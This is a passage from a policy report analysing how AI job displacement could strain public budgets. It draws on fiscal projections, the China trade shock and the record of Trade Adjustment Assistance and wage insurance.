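Countries without large AI companies are more likely to face a large gap. Ieong and colleagues, writing for the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that studies how to share the gains from AI, simulated six scenarios for an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the best scenario and 15 percent lower in the worst. With support for displaced workers, the decline reaches 28 percent, under spending assumptions they call relatively modest. OECD countries collect about a third of GDP in tax on average, so a loss of that size would equal about 9 percent of GDP every year. The worst scenario combines several unfavorable conditions, including profits that go to foreign AI companies and gains that reach consumers as free services. Ieong and colleagues do not present any of the scenarios as a prediction.

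The RAND study models far more displacement than the example does. Price and Suresh simulated the loss of every job and a transitional case in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce, with AI sold either at a monopoly price or at cost. They treat income support as a separate programme that would need its own funding. Ten percent of the American workforce is about 17 million people. Supporting them at the example's $50,000 each would cost $850 billion a year, which would raise the present federal deficit by more than 40 percent. Three years of support without new revenue would cost over $2.5 trillion.

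### Gains that depend on a smaller government

Thirty-year projections look much better, mostly for a reason that has little to do with tax. Dynan and colleagues built four scenarios on CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They assume Congress does not change fiscal policy in response to AI. Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How AI Might Impact the Economy*, an interview with Dynan, gives the scenarios' final debt levels.

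| Scenario | Extra productivity growth (points a year) | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion | About 135 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 | None | Richest fifth | About 125 |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 | 2 percent | Richest fifth | About 125 |
| Permanent displacement | 1.0 | 6 percent | Capital owners in the richest fifth | About 125 |

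Debt ends 39 points lower than projected in the shared-gains scenario and 49 points lower in the others. Of the 39 points, 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy, 7 from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 from higher revenue. Faster growth raises tax receipts in dollars, but as a share of GDP they are just 0.14 percent higher after three decades.

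Spending falls behind a faster-growing economy because Social Security pensions rise only with prices once a person has retired, and because CBO holds Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years of its faster-growth scenarios. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this continue, since it has kept most other spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If all spending kept pace with the economy, the extra tax revenue left for new purposes would be 0.14 percent of GDP, or about $45 billion in today's economy, which is half the cost of the example's support payments.

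The scenario with 3 million displaced workers does not measure a timing gap either, because Dynan and colleagues assume that longer hours or better skills among the remaining workers make up for all the lost labour, so the government loses no tax. They also leave out the extra benefits that displaced workers would claim. Paying $30,000 a year to 3 million people would cost about 0.3 percent of GDP, or some 8 points over thirty years before interest. Debt would still end well below CBO's projection, so the omission matters little over thirty years, but it matters a great deal in the first five, when the growth has barely begun.

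The income shift has a much larger effect. If the extra income in the permanent-displacement scenario went to both workers and capital owners in the richest fifth, debt would be 94 points lower instead of 49. The shift to capital removes about half of the gain, much as it does in the Yale estimate for 2030, although the two teams used different methods.

The result depends on public spending in Europe too. Bastani and colleagues assume that machines take over an extra 5 percent of tasks in the private economy and 2.5 percent in public services, and that each newly automated task at first costs 20 percent less. Output in the European Union then grows by 12 percent. If public services expand as much as households want, the deficit rises by nearly one percent of value added. If governments keep services at their present real level, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of value added. Services could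 grow by 7.3 percent without adding to the deficit, but households would want 11.3 percent.

The deficit in Greece and Slovakia rises more than three times as much as in the Netherlands or Luxembourg, mainly because Greek and Slovak taxes on labour exceed those on capital by a wider margin. These figures exclude extra benefits for displaced workers, so a government that restrained spending on hospitals and schools would still have to find money for income support.

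### Would tax revenue actually fall?

Some economists think the concern is overstated. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) calculated how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped below its starting level. With normal economic growth, the share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 52 percent in a single year. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by an average of about 0.1 percentage points a year. To keep revenue below the starting level for ten years, the share would have to reach roughly 21 percent. Long works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants faster adoption of new technology.

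Long's model reduces to a short formula:

*fall needed* = *T* × (1 − 1/(1 + *g*)) ÷ *w*

*T* is total tax revenue as a share of GDP, about 17 percent, *g* is the GDP growth rate, and *w* is the tax rate on labour income, which Long sets at 17 percent. The published results imply growth of about 4.5 percent a year, which gives a fall of 4.3 points. Long tests only whole points, so the answer is five points.

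The growth rate includes inflation, which raises the government's costs as well as its revenue. With real growth of 2 percent, a fall of about two points is enough to reduce real revenue.

The labour tax rate also looks low. CBO's figures for 2025 put payroll taxes at 5.8 percent of GDP and individual income taxes at 8.7 percent. If four-fifths of the income tax falls on labour, as Korinek and Lockwood estimate, the rate is about 22 percent. With that rate and 2 percent real growth, the required fall shrinks to about 1.5 points.

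Long's model also assumes that income shifting from wages to profits brings in no tax, which biases it against the conclusion that revenue would keep growing. If the government collected 15 percent on that income, the rate Dynan and colleagues use for capital income, the labour share would have to fall by more than ten points at Long's growth rate to stop revenue growing, even with the higher labour tax rate. This strengthens Long's conclusion for the long run. A zero rate is more realistic for the first few years, while firms use expensing to postpone tax on the new profits.

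More importantly, a timing gap can open even while revenue rises. If the 3 million displaced workers had all earned $78,000, the labour share would drop by only about 0.7 percentage points, far short of Long's threshold, and total revenue would still rise. Yet the government would be $150 billion a year worse off than it had planned. Long also leaves out support costs, and ordinary revenue growth is not spare money, because CBO expects revenue to rise by $289 billion between fiscal 2026 and 2027 and spending to rise by $323 billion. Long is probably right that a collapse of the tax base is unlikely, but a government could face several years of large shortfalls without one.

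### What ten-year and thirty-year totals hide

The illustrative example shows how a total over many years can hide an early gap. Over ten years, support and lost tax cost $1.5 trillion. If new revenue kept rising by $50 billion a year, it would bring in $1.4 trillion, leaving a ten-year shortfall of just $100 billion. But the government would have been $600 billion short by the end of year five. Over fifteen years there would be a surplus of $1.65 trillion, but workers displaced in year one would still have needed support in year two.

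Growth makes this worse because its benefits compound, so they start small. In the scenarios with an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year, Dynan and colleagues expect GDP to be about 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty. Riedl's revenue gains also come mostly in later years. If they rise in a straight line from 2028 to 2036, only about 16 percent of the money arrives in the first three of those nine years. Displacement costs can rise faster, since a firm can close a department in a month.

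The projections also differ in whether they have a calendar at all and in what they count as support.

| Projection | Period of the main result | Cost of support |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab, July 2026 | 2030 | Left out |
| Yale Budget Lab, May 2026 | 2035 | Counted at two levels |
| Riedl | 2028 to 2036 | Counted as a share of new revenue |
| Harris and colleagues | 2036 | Higher enrolment in existing programmes |
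| Ieong and colleagues | Ten-year total | Counted in the 28 percent figure |
| Price and Suresh | Scenarios, no dates | Separate recommendation |
| Dynan and colleagues | 2056 | Left out |
| Bastani and colleagues | Before and after automation, no dates | Left out |
| Long | Ten years, year by year | Left out |

Dynan and colleagues state that they do not address AI's immediate effects. They also model displacement at a moderate pace, and warn that faster change would be more disruptive. Bastani and colleagues' model does not cover the early years. A favourable result from either team is therefore not evidence that income support would be affordable in the first years.

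### Faster job losses and longer delays

Changing one assumption at a time in the illustrative example shows which ones matter most. Sums are in billions of dollars, before interest.

| Change to the example | Year the gap closes | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 600 |
| Revenue starts after one year instead of three | 4 | 300 |
| Revenue starts after five years | 8 | 900 |
| Revenue rises by 25 a year instead of 50 | 9 | 825 |
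| 6 million people displaced, same revenue | 9 | 1,650 |
| 6 million people displaced, twice the revenue | 6 | 1,200 |
| Support of $5,500 a person instead of $30,000 | 5 | 256 |
| Half of the displaced find similar jobs after two years | 5 | 400 |
| Job losses spread evenly over five years, same revenue | 6 | 300 |
| Revenue levels off at 100 a year | Never | 50 more every year |

Each extra year of delay adds $150 billion to the total gap. Doubling the number of displaced people nearly triples the gap if revenue does not grow with displacement, because the government pays more each year and revenue takes longer to catch up. Cutting support to $5,500 reduces the gap by more than half but shifts the loss to displaced households.

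Slower displacement halves the shortfall if the timing of revenue doesn't depend on the pace of job losses, for example because AI companies become profitable at about the same date whatever other employers do. It helps less if each of the five yearly rounds of job losses brings its own revenue, starting after three years and rising by $10 billion a year. The worst year then costs $120 billion instead of $150 billion, but the total is still $550 billion and the gap closes only in year eight.

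The stronger reason to expect slower displacement to cost less is that fewer people lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues point out that when demand for a skill falls gradually, some workers who have it retire and newcomers choose other fields. The government may then lose wage taxes from young people who never started in those jobs, as with the entry-level jobs described earlier, rather than pay more in benefits.

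If revenue levels off at $100 billion a year, the shortfall is permanent, but the figures are the same as in the original example through year five.

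## What happened to workers and public budgets after the China trade shock?

The surge of Chinese imports after 2000 is the closest recent case to automation job losses that has a long record. Particular workers lost their jobs within a few years, while the gains spread thinly across the country. Economists have followed the affected places up to 2019 and can say what workers lost, how much the government paid them and who took the jobs that came later.

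### How economists measured the damage

American imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $122 billion in 2000 and $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars. Exports to China reached only $57 billion. Import growth sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Between 1991 and 2007, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent.

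Many other things happened in those years, so the fall alone does not show what imports did. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. Some had specialised in goods that China came to export, such as furniture and toys, and others had not. The economists gave each area a score for its exposure to Chinese imports, which in simpler letters than theirs is:

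*exposure* = sum over all industries of (*a* ÷ *n*) × (*m* ÷ *t*)

Here *a* is the number of local workers in an industry, *n* the number nationwide, *m* the rise in Chinese imports of that industry's goods, and *t* the number of workers in the area. Suppose a town of 10,000 workers has 2,000 of the country's 500,000 furniture makers, and furniture imports from China rise by $5 billion. The town has 0.4 percent of the furniture makers, so its share of the increase is $20 million, and its exposure rises by $2,000 per worker.

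Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which would also raise American employment and hide the damage from import competition. The economists therefore used China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict its exports to the United States. Export growth common to all these markets probably reflects changes inside China. The method would still mislead if the same industries were declining in every rich country for another reason, such as automation. A separate estimate, based on how China's exports grew relative to America's, also showed fewer factory jobs and lower household wages in exposed areas.

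For every additional $1,000 per worker in exposure to Chinese imports, the share of working-age adults with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points. Factory jobs accounted for 0.60 points of that decline. Average weekly pay fell by about 0.8 percent, and the drop came outside manufacturing, where former factory workers were looking for work and local customers had less to spend. Adults who had never attended college lost jobs at almost three times the rate of those who had.

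Only about a quarter of the people who lost their jobs counted as unemployed, because the rest stopped looking for work. Income support triggered by the unemployment rate would therefore have missed most of the job losses.

### What the government paid and what households lost

For the same $1,000 of exposure, wage income fell by $549 a year per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by $58 per resident, including children and retirees, or between $80 and $90 per working-age adult. Transfers therefore replaced about 15 percent of the lost wages. Medical care made up almost a third of the increase in transfers, and without it they replaced about a tenth of the lost wages.

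Payroll tax on $549 of wages is about $84. The government therefore lost roughly as much in payroll tax as it paid out in extra transfers, before counting lost income tax. Households still bore most of the loss.

Autor and colleagues also broke the transfers down by programme.

| Programme | Extra dollars per resident a year, per $1,000 of exposure | Share of total (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | 18.27 | 32 |
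| Social Security retirement pensions | 10.00 | 17 |
| Social Security disability insurance | 8.40 | 15 |
| Income assistance, including food aid | 7.20 | 12 |
| Education and training aid | 3.71 | 6 |
| Unemployment benefits | 3.42 | 6 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| Other | 6.50 | 11 |
| Total | 57.73 | 100 |

The estimate for disability insurance is statistically significant, while those for medical and unemployment benefits are not. Even so, Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress designed for people who lose jobs to imports, clearly played a tiny part, since disability payments rose more than thirty times as much. About one in ten people who lost work because of imports moved onto disability insurance, and most recipients stay on it until they retire or die. A job loss in 2003 could therefore still be costing the federal government money in 2020.

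The extra transfers came to about $11,000 a year per lost job, or roughly $17,000 in today's money. That is a little over half the $30,000 per person in the $600 billion example, and some of the money went to people who had kept their jobs but earned less.

Altogether, the economists attribute $83 a year in extra transfers per resident to Chinese competition by 2007. If the differences between areas hold for the country as a whole, that comes to about $25 billion a year for 300 million residents, or less than 0.2 percent of GDP. The federal budget could absorb that amount without special financing.

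### How long the losses lasted

China's exports stopped gaining on those of other countries around 2010, so the affected areas had nine years to recover before the pandemic. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that most had not recovered. They estimate that import competition after 2000 lowered the share of working-age adults in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points by 2019. This was just over half of the total fall, or about 2.7 million jobs in a working-age population of 175 million. A lower overall employment rate accounted for 86 percent of the loss, so other work replaced few of the lost factory jobs.

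Between 2000 and 2019, income per person grew 1.8 percentage points less in a heavily exposed area (at the 75th percentile) than in a lightly exposed one (at the 25th), though this estimate is only marginally significant. Transfers stayed higher throughout, again mostly through Social Security and Medicare. Programmes for poor households barely responded, even though incomes had fallen.

Areas with few graduates suffered most. Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the areas of the country most exposed to the shock. Hickory was a furniture centre where 43 percent of working-age adults had factory jobs in 2000. Only 16 percent of Hickory's working-age adults had a degree, compared with 34 percent in Raleigh. In areas with below-average education, employment rates were still depressed in 2019. In better-educated areas, the gap in income per person had almost closed by 2016,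 partly because many working-age people had moved away.

Later research revised part of this account. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records on individual workers from 2000 to 2019 and found that the exposed places eventually gained jobs, but mostly for people other than the original workers. The table shows, in percentage points, the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, a typical difference between areas.

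| Effect of higher exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, relative to working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, relative to working-age population in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Share of current working-age adults with a job | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The number of jobs in these areas recovered, but the population also grew, so the employment rate did not recover. The new jobs went largely to people who were children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. More than half of these jobs were in health care and education, and most were in relatively low-paying industries.

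The people who worked in manufacturing in 2000 were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to move to another area, and Autor and colleagues describe them as ageing in place. These workers' employment rate was about one percentage point lower in 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019, but many had moved into lower-paying industries. The working-paper version of the study reports that they never fully regained their lost earnings.

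Autor and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that federal money helped create the new jobs. In their account, as former factory workers retired, their pensions and Medicare brought income into the area, and hospitals and clinics hired younger people to look after them.

Most of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment happened because young men without degrees never took factory jobs, rather than because of layoffs. The white-collar jobs missing in 2026 follow the same pattern.

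### What happened to local public services

Local governments in the United States raise about 61 percent of their revenue themselves, and property tax makes up around four-fifths of their tax revenue. When a factory town loses jobs, house prices and shop sales weaken, which reduces the town's revenue. In *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, Feler and Senses (2017) used the same exposure measure to study the effects on local public services.

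For each $1,000 of exposure per worker, local spending per resident fell by 7.7 percent on welfare, 6.8 percent on public housing, 2.4 percent on public transport and 0.9 percent on education, relative to less exposed areas. Spending on police and fire services did not change, but property crime rose by 3.5 percent. Demand for many of these services was growing at the time. More households were poor, and more teenagers stayed in school because there was less work for people without qualifications, so class sizes rose.

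Grants from higher levels of government did not make up the difference. About 85 percent of these grants come from the states, and the formulas depend on factors such as population and poverty in census years, not on how much revenue a town has just lost. A state with many factory towns also lost revenue of its own. Local governments also could not easily borrow until conditions improved because, as Dynan and colleagues note, state and local fiscal rules keep operating budgets close to balance. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022) repeated the analysis with different samples, and the results generally held.

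Research by the economists Pierce and Schott, cited by Autor and colleagues, links import competition to more deaths from drug and alcohol abuse. Exposed areas also saw more single-parent households and more children in poverty. Some of this eventually costs public money, but the transfer figures above stop at 2007, so they capture only the early costs.

### Did the country gain, and did the winners pay?

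Comparisons between areas cannot show whether the United States as a whole gained or lost, because they miss any effect that was the same in every area. Two trade models reviewed by Autor and colleagues estimate an average national gain of about 0.2 percent of income. A study of consumer prices by Jaravel and Sager implies a gain of about 1.25 percent.

The number of commuting zones left worse off overall depends on the size of the gain. With a gain of 0.22 percent, 223 zones, home to a third of Americans, were worse off. With a gain of 1.25 percent, 82 zones were, with 6 percent of the population.

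Some studies also find smaller or offsetting effects on jobs. Subtracting American exports to China from imports in the 2013 study shrinks the estimated effect on factory employment by about a quarter. Research by Bloom and colleagues, like the later work on areas similar to Hickory, finds that overall employment fell mainly in places with few graduates. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs because they sold far more to China, and some Japanese regions gained jobs because local firms could buy cheaper parts. These findings weaken the claim that trade with China reduced total American employment, but they do little to weaken the evidence about the exposed areas, which is the evidence that matters for income support.

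On either estimate of the national gain, the winners could have compensated the losers. Personal income was about $40,000 a person in 2007, so a gain of 0.22 percent is worth about $88 a person each year and a gain of 1.25 percent about $500. The 2013 study attributes $51 a person in extra transfers to Chinese competition from 2000 to 2007.

Congress never taxed those gains to pay for the losses. Much of the gain reached households as lower prices, which the federal government barely taxes. Companies that earned more by importing paid ordinary corporate tax. Congress cut income tax rates in 2001 and the rates on dividends and capital gains in 2003, while the job losses were growing.

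The extra transfers came from programmes that already existed. Payroll taxes fund most of Social Security and the hospital part of Medicare, so workers elsewhere in the country paid for much of the support. Borrowing covered some of the rest, because the federal government has run a deficit every year since fiscal 2002. In effect, this was bridge borrowing without a plan to repay it from the gains from trade.

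In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods, taxing the buyers who had gained from cheap imports. By then most of the lost factory jobs had been gone for a decade, and no law directed the money to the workers who had lost them. According to the research that Autor and colleagues review, the tariffs raised prices but did not raise employment in the protected industries.

### When the costs and the recovery came

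The losses came quickly. By 2007, six years after China joined the World Trade Organization, the effect on manufacturing employment was already about 80 percent as large as it would be in 2019. Local jobs began to recover only after 2010, and most of the recovery came after 2014. A government planning three years of support for these areas would have stopped paying long before local jobs recovered.

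Local job growth would also have been a poor signal for ending support, because people other than the displaced workers were taking the jobs. A trigger would need to be based on the people who lost work, for example on the earnings of those who were employed in the affected industries at the start. American tax and payroll records make this possible, but the results arrive with a delay.

The evidence also suggests that a government that offers no support designed for displaced workers may end up paying for them anyway, through disability insurance and early retirement. Payments from those programmes start late and seldom end. They also discourage people from returning to work, because people on disability insurance can lose the benefit if they earn too much. Temporary support that allowed people to work might have cost more in the early years and less later, though no study cited here tests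 that directly.

### How AI displacement could differ

AI may cause far more job losses than Chinese imports did. The 2.7 million factory jobs lost to those imports disappeared over nearly two decades. In the most severe scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the number of workers falls by 6 percent, which would put about 10 million people out of work. The federal government could pay for the China shock out of existing programmes because most of the country was still growing and paying wage taxes. It would have less tax revenue if wage income fell in every region at once.

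Office work is spread across more places than furniture making, so fewer towns would lose their main employer. Better-educated areas recovered faster from the China shock, which is also encouraging. But part of that recovery depended on people moving to places with more work, and moving helps much less if the same jobs are disappearing everywhere.

Many of the jobs at risk from AI pay better than the factory jobs did. Dynan and colleagues cite research in which AI narrows the pay gap if it is a closer substitute for highly skilled workers than less skilled workers are. If a single filer loses a job paying $150,000, the federal government loses about $47,700 a year in payroll and income tax, more than twice the loss for the claims processor. Unemployment benefits are capped, so they would not rise in proportion.

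The programmes that paid out most after the China shock would reach fewer people who lose work to AI, because they mainly serve older workers who retire early or have health problems that keep them from working. The clearest evidence of AI's effect on jobs so far concerns people aged 22 to 25, who are decades away from a pension. Many of them have not worked long enough to claim disability insurance. Without new legislation, the government would spend less on them than it did on factory workers, and their families would bear more of the cost.

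The gains from AI may be easier to tax than the gains from Chinese imports were, at least in the United States. Cheaper imports mostly benefited shoppers and Chinese producers, whereas some of the largest AI companies are American and will owe American corporate tax once they report large profits. Countries that buy their AI from abroad are in a position closer to that of the United States after 2000.

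## What did Trade Adjustment Assistance achieve, and how was it funded?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was the American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Congress created it in 1962, rewrote it many times and closed it to new applicants in 2022. It paid out very little during the China trade shock, but no other American programme has tried for so long to help people displaced by a change that benefited the country as a whole. Leibenluft (2026) writes in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that officials, members of Congress and AI companies have pointed to TAA as a model for AI job losses, often with little thought about why it fell short. Leibenluft, who was a budget official in the Biden administration, wrote the paper for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group that studies inequality.

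### Who qualified and what they received

Workers applied in two stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021). First, a group of workers, or their union, employer or state, sent a two-page petition to the Department of Labor. An investigator then checked whether foreign trade had "contributed importantly" to the job losses, meaning it was a significant cause but not necessarily the largest. A group could qualify if competing imports had risen while the firm's sales or output fell, if the firm had moved the work abroad, or if it had lost business with another firm whose workers already qualified. Approval covered everyone the firm laid off from up to a year before the petition until two years after the decision.

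Each worker then applied separately for benefits, mainly extended unemployment pay. When state benefits ran out, the federal government kept paying the same weekly amount to workers enrolled in approved training, for up to 130 weeks in all. If the New Jersey insurer had sent its claims work to India under these rules, instead of giving it to an AI system, the claims processor could have received $900 a week at 2026 benefit rates. Over 130 weeks that comes to $117,000, provided the training lasted the whole time. A worker who loses the same job to software gets 26 weeks of benefits, or $23,400.

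The programme also paid for the training. Courses completed in fiscal 2019 lasted an average of 459 days and cost an average of $15,087. A quarter of trainees dropped out. A tax credit covered 72.5 percent of health insurance premiums until the end of 2021.

Workers aged 50 or over could instead choose *wage insurance*, which paid half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years. The new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. The limits suited factory workers better than office staff. The claims processor would reach the cap after eight months in a job at $48,000 and would receive nothing in a job at $52,000.

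### Expansions, reversions and lapses

For more than six years after 1962, the government approved none of the 26 applications it received for assistance. Workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss, and the commission in charge applied the rule strictly. Congress loosened the test in 1974 and required a decision within 60 days. The number of approved workers rose from about 59,000 in fiscal 1975 to nearly 600,000 in fiscal 1980. In 1981 Congress cut the benefits, and the Reagan administration judged applications more strictly, so the approval rate fell from 81 percent to below 15 percent. Applications fell too, and one expert suspected that many workers thought the programme no longer existed.

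Congress usually expanded TAA to win votes for trade deals and set an expiry date each time. The rules changed seven times after 2008.

| Period | Who could newly qualify | Money for training |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to early 2011 | Goods, service and public-sector workers | Increased |
| February to October 2011 | Goods workers | Back to earlier rules |
| Late 2011 to 2013 | Goods and private service workers | Close to the 2009 level |
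| 2014 to mid-2015 | Goods workers | Back to the 2002 level |
| Mid-2015 to mid-2021 | Goods and private service workers | At most $450 million a year |
| Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | Goods workers | At most $220 million a year |
| Since July 2022 | Nobody | Existing participants only |

The first reversion came while unemployment was still about 9 percent. After the final lapse, workers laid off after 30 June 2022 could not join the programme, even if their firm had an approved petition (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022). In the eight months before the lapse, the House passed two bills that would have extended the programme through fiscal 2028, but neither extension became law (Congressional Research Service, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*, 2023). In March 2026, Representative Sánchez drafted a bill to renew the programme, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

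### Who paid

Congress funded TAA each year from general federal revenue. Extended unemployment pay and wage insurance were entitlements, so everyone who qualified received them. Congress appropriated money for them based on estimates, and any surplus went back to the Treasury. Funding for training had a fixed cap. When automatic budget cuts took $36 million from the programme in fiscal 2021, the Department of Labor took all of it from training rather than from cash benefits.

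A government facing sudden job losses would want the first arrangement because its funding grows with the number of claims, while capped training money runs out. At $15,087 a course, $450 million would pay for about 30,000 courses, enough for 1 percent of the 3 million displaced workers in the $600 billion example.

The program's total cost stayed low because few workers received benefits, although spending per recipient was substantial (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*).

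| Period | Workers | Federal money |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 and 2011 | About 200,000 a year | Under $1 billion a year |
| 2021 | 21,286 | $441 million |
| Fiscal 2023 | 6,886 | $494 million appropriated, before automatic cuts |
| 2009 to 2022, total | 341,311 | $9.2 billion |

Many workers stayed in the program for more than a year, so the yearly counts include some of the same people. The fiscal 2023 figure comes from a fact sheet, *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), which also reports that more than 100,000 workers were certified in a typical year. Far fewer workers joined the program in 2021.

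The total works out at about $27,000 per worker, less than one year of the $30,000 support in the example. At that rate, 3 million people would cost about $81 billion, almost nine times what the programme spent in those fourteen years.

TAA's coverage was poor even when the need was greatest. According to Leibenluft, the United States lost as many as 2 million jobs to Chinese imports in the early to mid-2000s. TAA covered an average of 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

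Congress twice passed laws to fund the programme from import revenue, but neither arrangement took effect. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-618* (1975) set up a trust fund and authorised payments into it from customs duties. The payments still needed a later appropriation, and the government never put the fund into operation. In 1988 Congress tried a fee of up to 0.15 percent on all imports, to be paid into a new trust fund. The president first had to seek changes to international trade rules, and could drop the fee after two years if it was not in the national economic interest. President George H. W. Bush dropped it in August 1990, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*.

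Reserving a tax by law for one purpose is called *earmarking*. The 1988 fee would have suited a sudden shock because importers pay at the border, so revenue would have risen as the imports arrived rather than after companies reported profits. On the $330 billion of goods imported from China in 2007, it would have raised about $500 million in one year. That would have covered all of TAA's spending in 2021, but only a small part of what the exposed workers lost.

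### Did it help the people it reached?

For decades the evaluations were discouraging. The research company Mathematica and its partners carried out the most widely cited one for the Department of Labor. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, matched participants with similar people who had claimed only unemployment benefits and surveyed both groups. After four years, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had received less income overall, even counting their TAA payments, because they had spent so long in training and out of work. In a companion report, *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Dolfin and Schochet (2012) weighed the gains against the costs. Leibenluft gives the evaluation's estimate as a net loss to society of $53,802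 per participant, excluding any benefit from making freer trade politically possible.

A later study, Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), reached the opposite conclusion. Some Department of Labor investigators approved far more petitions than others did in the same industry, and which investigator handled a case was close to random. Hyman could therefore use 20 years of earnings records to compare otherwise similar workers who had lenient or strict investigators. Workers who got into the programme gave up about $10,000 of income while training, but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better prospects. The gains faded over time in states where training was short.

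The studies probably disagree mainly because of their comparison groups. The 2012 evaluation used matching, which can only account for differences that appear in the records. TAA participants may have had worse job prospects from the start, since most came from firms in the middle of mass layoffs, and workers who expect a new job within weeks have little reason to start a long course. If so, the evaluation wrongly counted some of their difficulties as effects of the programme. Hyman's method avoids this problem because how readily an investigator approves petitions has nothing to do with a worker's prospects. However, it measures the effect only for borderline petitions, on which investigators disagreed, and workers with clear cases may have gained more or less.

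Timing also mattered, because the four-year follow-up left little time for a course lasting well over a year to show benefits, and it overlapped with the Great Recession, when few employers were hiring. A longer follow-up alone would probably not have reversed the result, because Hyman found large gains early on. The recession is the more worrying explanation for AI planning, since retraining would also fail if automation left few jobs to train for.

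The programme was also meant to keep voters willing to accept imports. Leibenluft cites Margalit's research on the 2004 election, which found that job losses to foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote more where the government had rejected more TAA applications. Kim and Pelc found that counties with more successful petitions were less likely to ask for tariff protection. These are correlations, but they suggest that refusing people help can weaken support for the policy that displaced them.

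### Wage insurance and the age-50 cut-off

The strongest evidence is on wage insurance, which more than 30,000 people received between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each. Hyman and colleagues studied 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms that had petitioned for TAA. They compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with people who lost them just after. The two groups were alike except that the older group could claim wage insurance.

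The rules for disability insurance also change at 50, which draws some people out of work. The researchers therefore measured the jump at age 50 among workers whose TAA petitions had failed, who could get disability insurance but not wage insurance, and subtracted it.

Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero by the fourth. Workers who narrowly missed out earned a total of $68,630 over four years, and eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner, as eligible workers' first spell without work was about three months shorter.

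Standard theory predicts that wage insurance makes people search harder and accept lower pay. The researchers found no sign of lower pay, perhaps because job offers get worse the longer someone is out of work, so returning sooner made up for being less choosy. Eligible workers also did not change industry or move more often.

Hyman and colleagues then compared the government's payments with the extra tax it collected and the unemployment benefits it saved. Even on conservative assumptions, the government gained more than it spent. As a rough calculation, payroll tax on $18,000 of earnings is about $2,750, and 13 fewer weeks of benefits at $387 a week, the national average in early 2020, save about $5,000. The total is almost $7,800, before counting any income tax, against an average payment of $5,600. The cost per eligible worker was lower than that, because some eligible workers never claimed.

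Getting someone back to work saves money on benefits only if they would otherwise still be drawing them. Workers on TAA often would have been, because it offered up to 130 weeks. Ordinary state insurance ends after 26 weeks or sooner, so getting someone back to work in the ninth month saves nothing on unemployment benefits. The result would be weaker in Alabama, where benefits stop after 14 weeks, than in a programme that supported people for years.

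### What a self-financing benefit would do to the gap

A benefit that pays for itself within four years, through wage taxes and lower benefit payments, needs little or no bridge borrowing, and the government would not have to wait for profits from automation. Most of the repayment would come early, since the effect on employment is largest in the first two years.

Wage insurance would still leave most of the gap open. Suppose all 3 million displaced people in the $600 billion example could find lower-paid work, and wage insurance helped each of them start three months sooner. The government would save $7,500 in support per person and collect perhaps $2,500 more in tax, for a total of $30 billion. If everyone drew the average $5,600 subsidy, the program would cost about $17 billion, leaving a net saving of $13 billion, or about 2 percent of the gap.

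The result may also not hold at a larger scale. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for this wage insurance, so their faster return to work hardly affected anyone else. If millions of people were eligible while vacancies were scarce, many would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other claimants. For each of those jobs, the government would pay the subsidy and save nothing on benefits overall. On the rough figures above, the scheme would stop paying for itself if more than about 28 percent of the extra jobs were taken from other claimants. Employers did not know which applicants were eligible under TAA, and they might offer lower wages if they knew that the government would make up half the difference between a worker's old and new pay.

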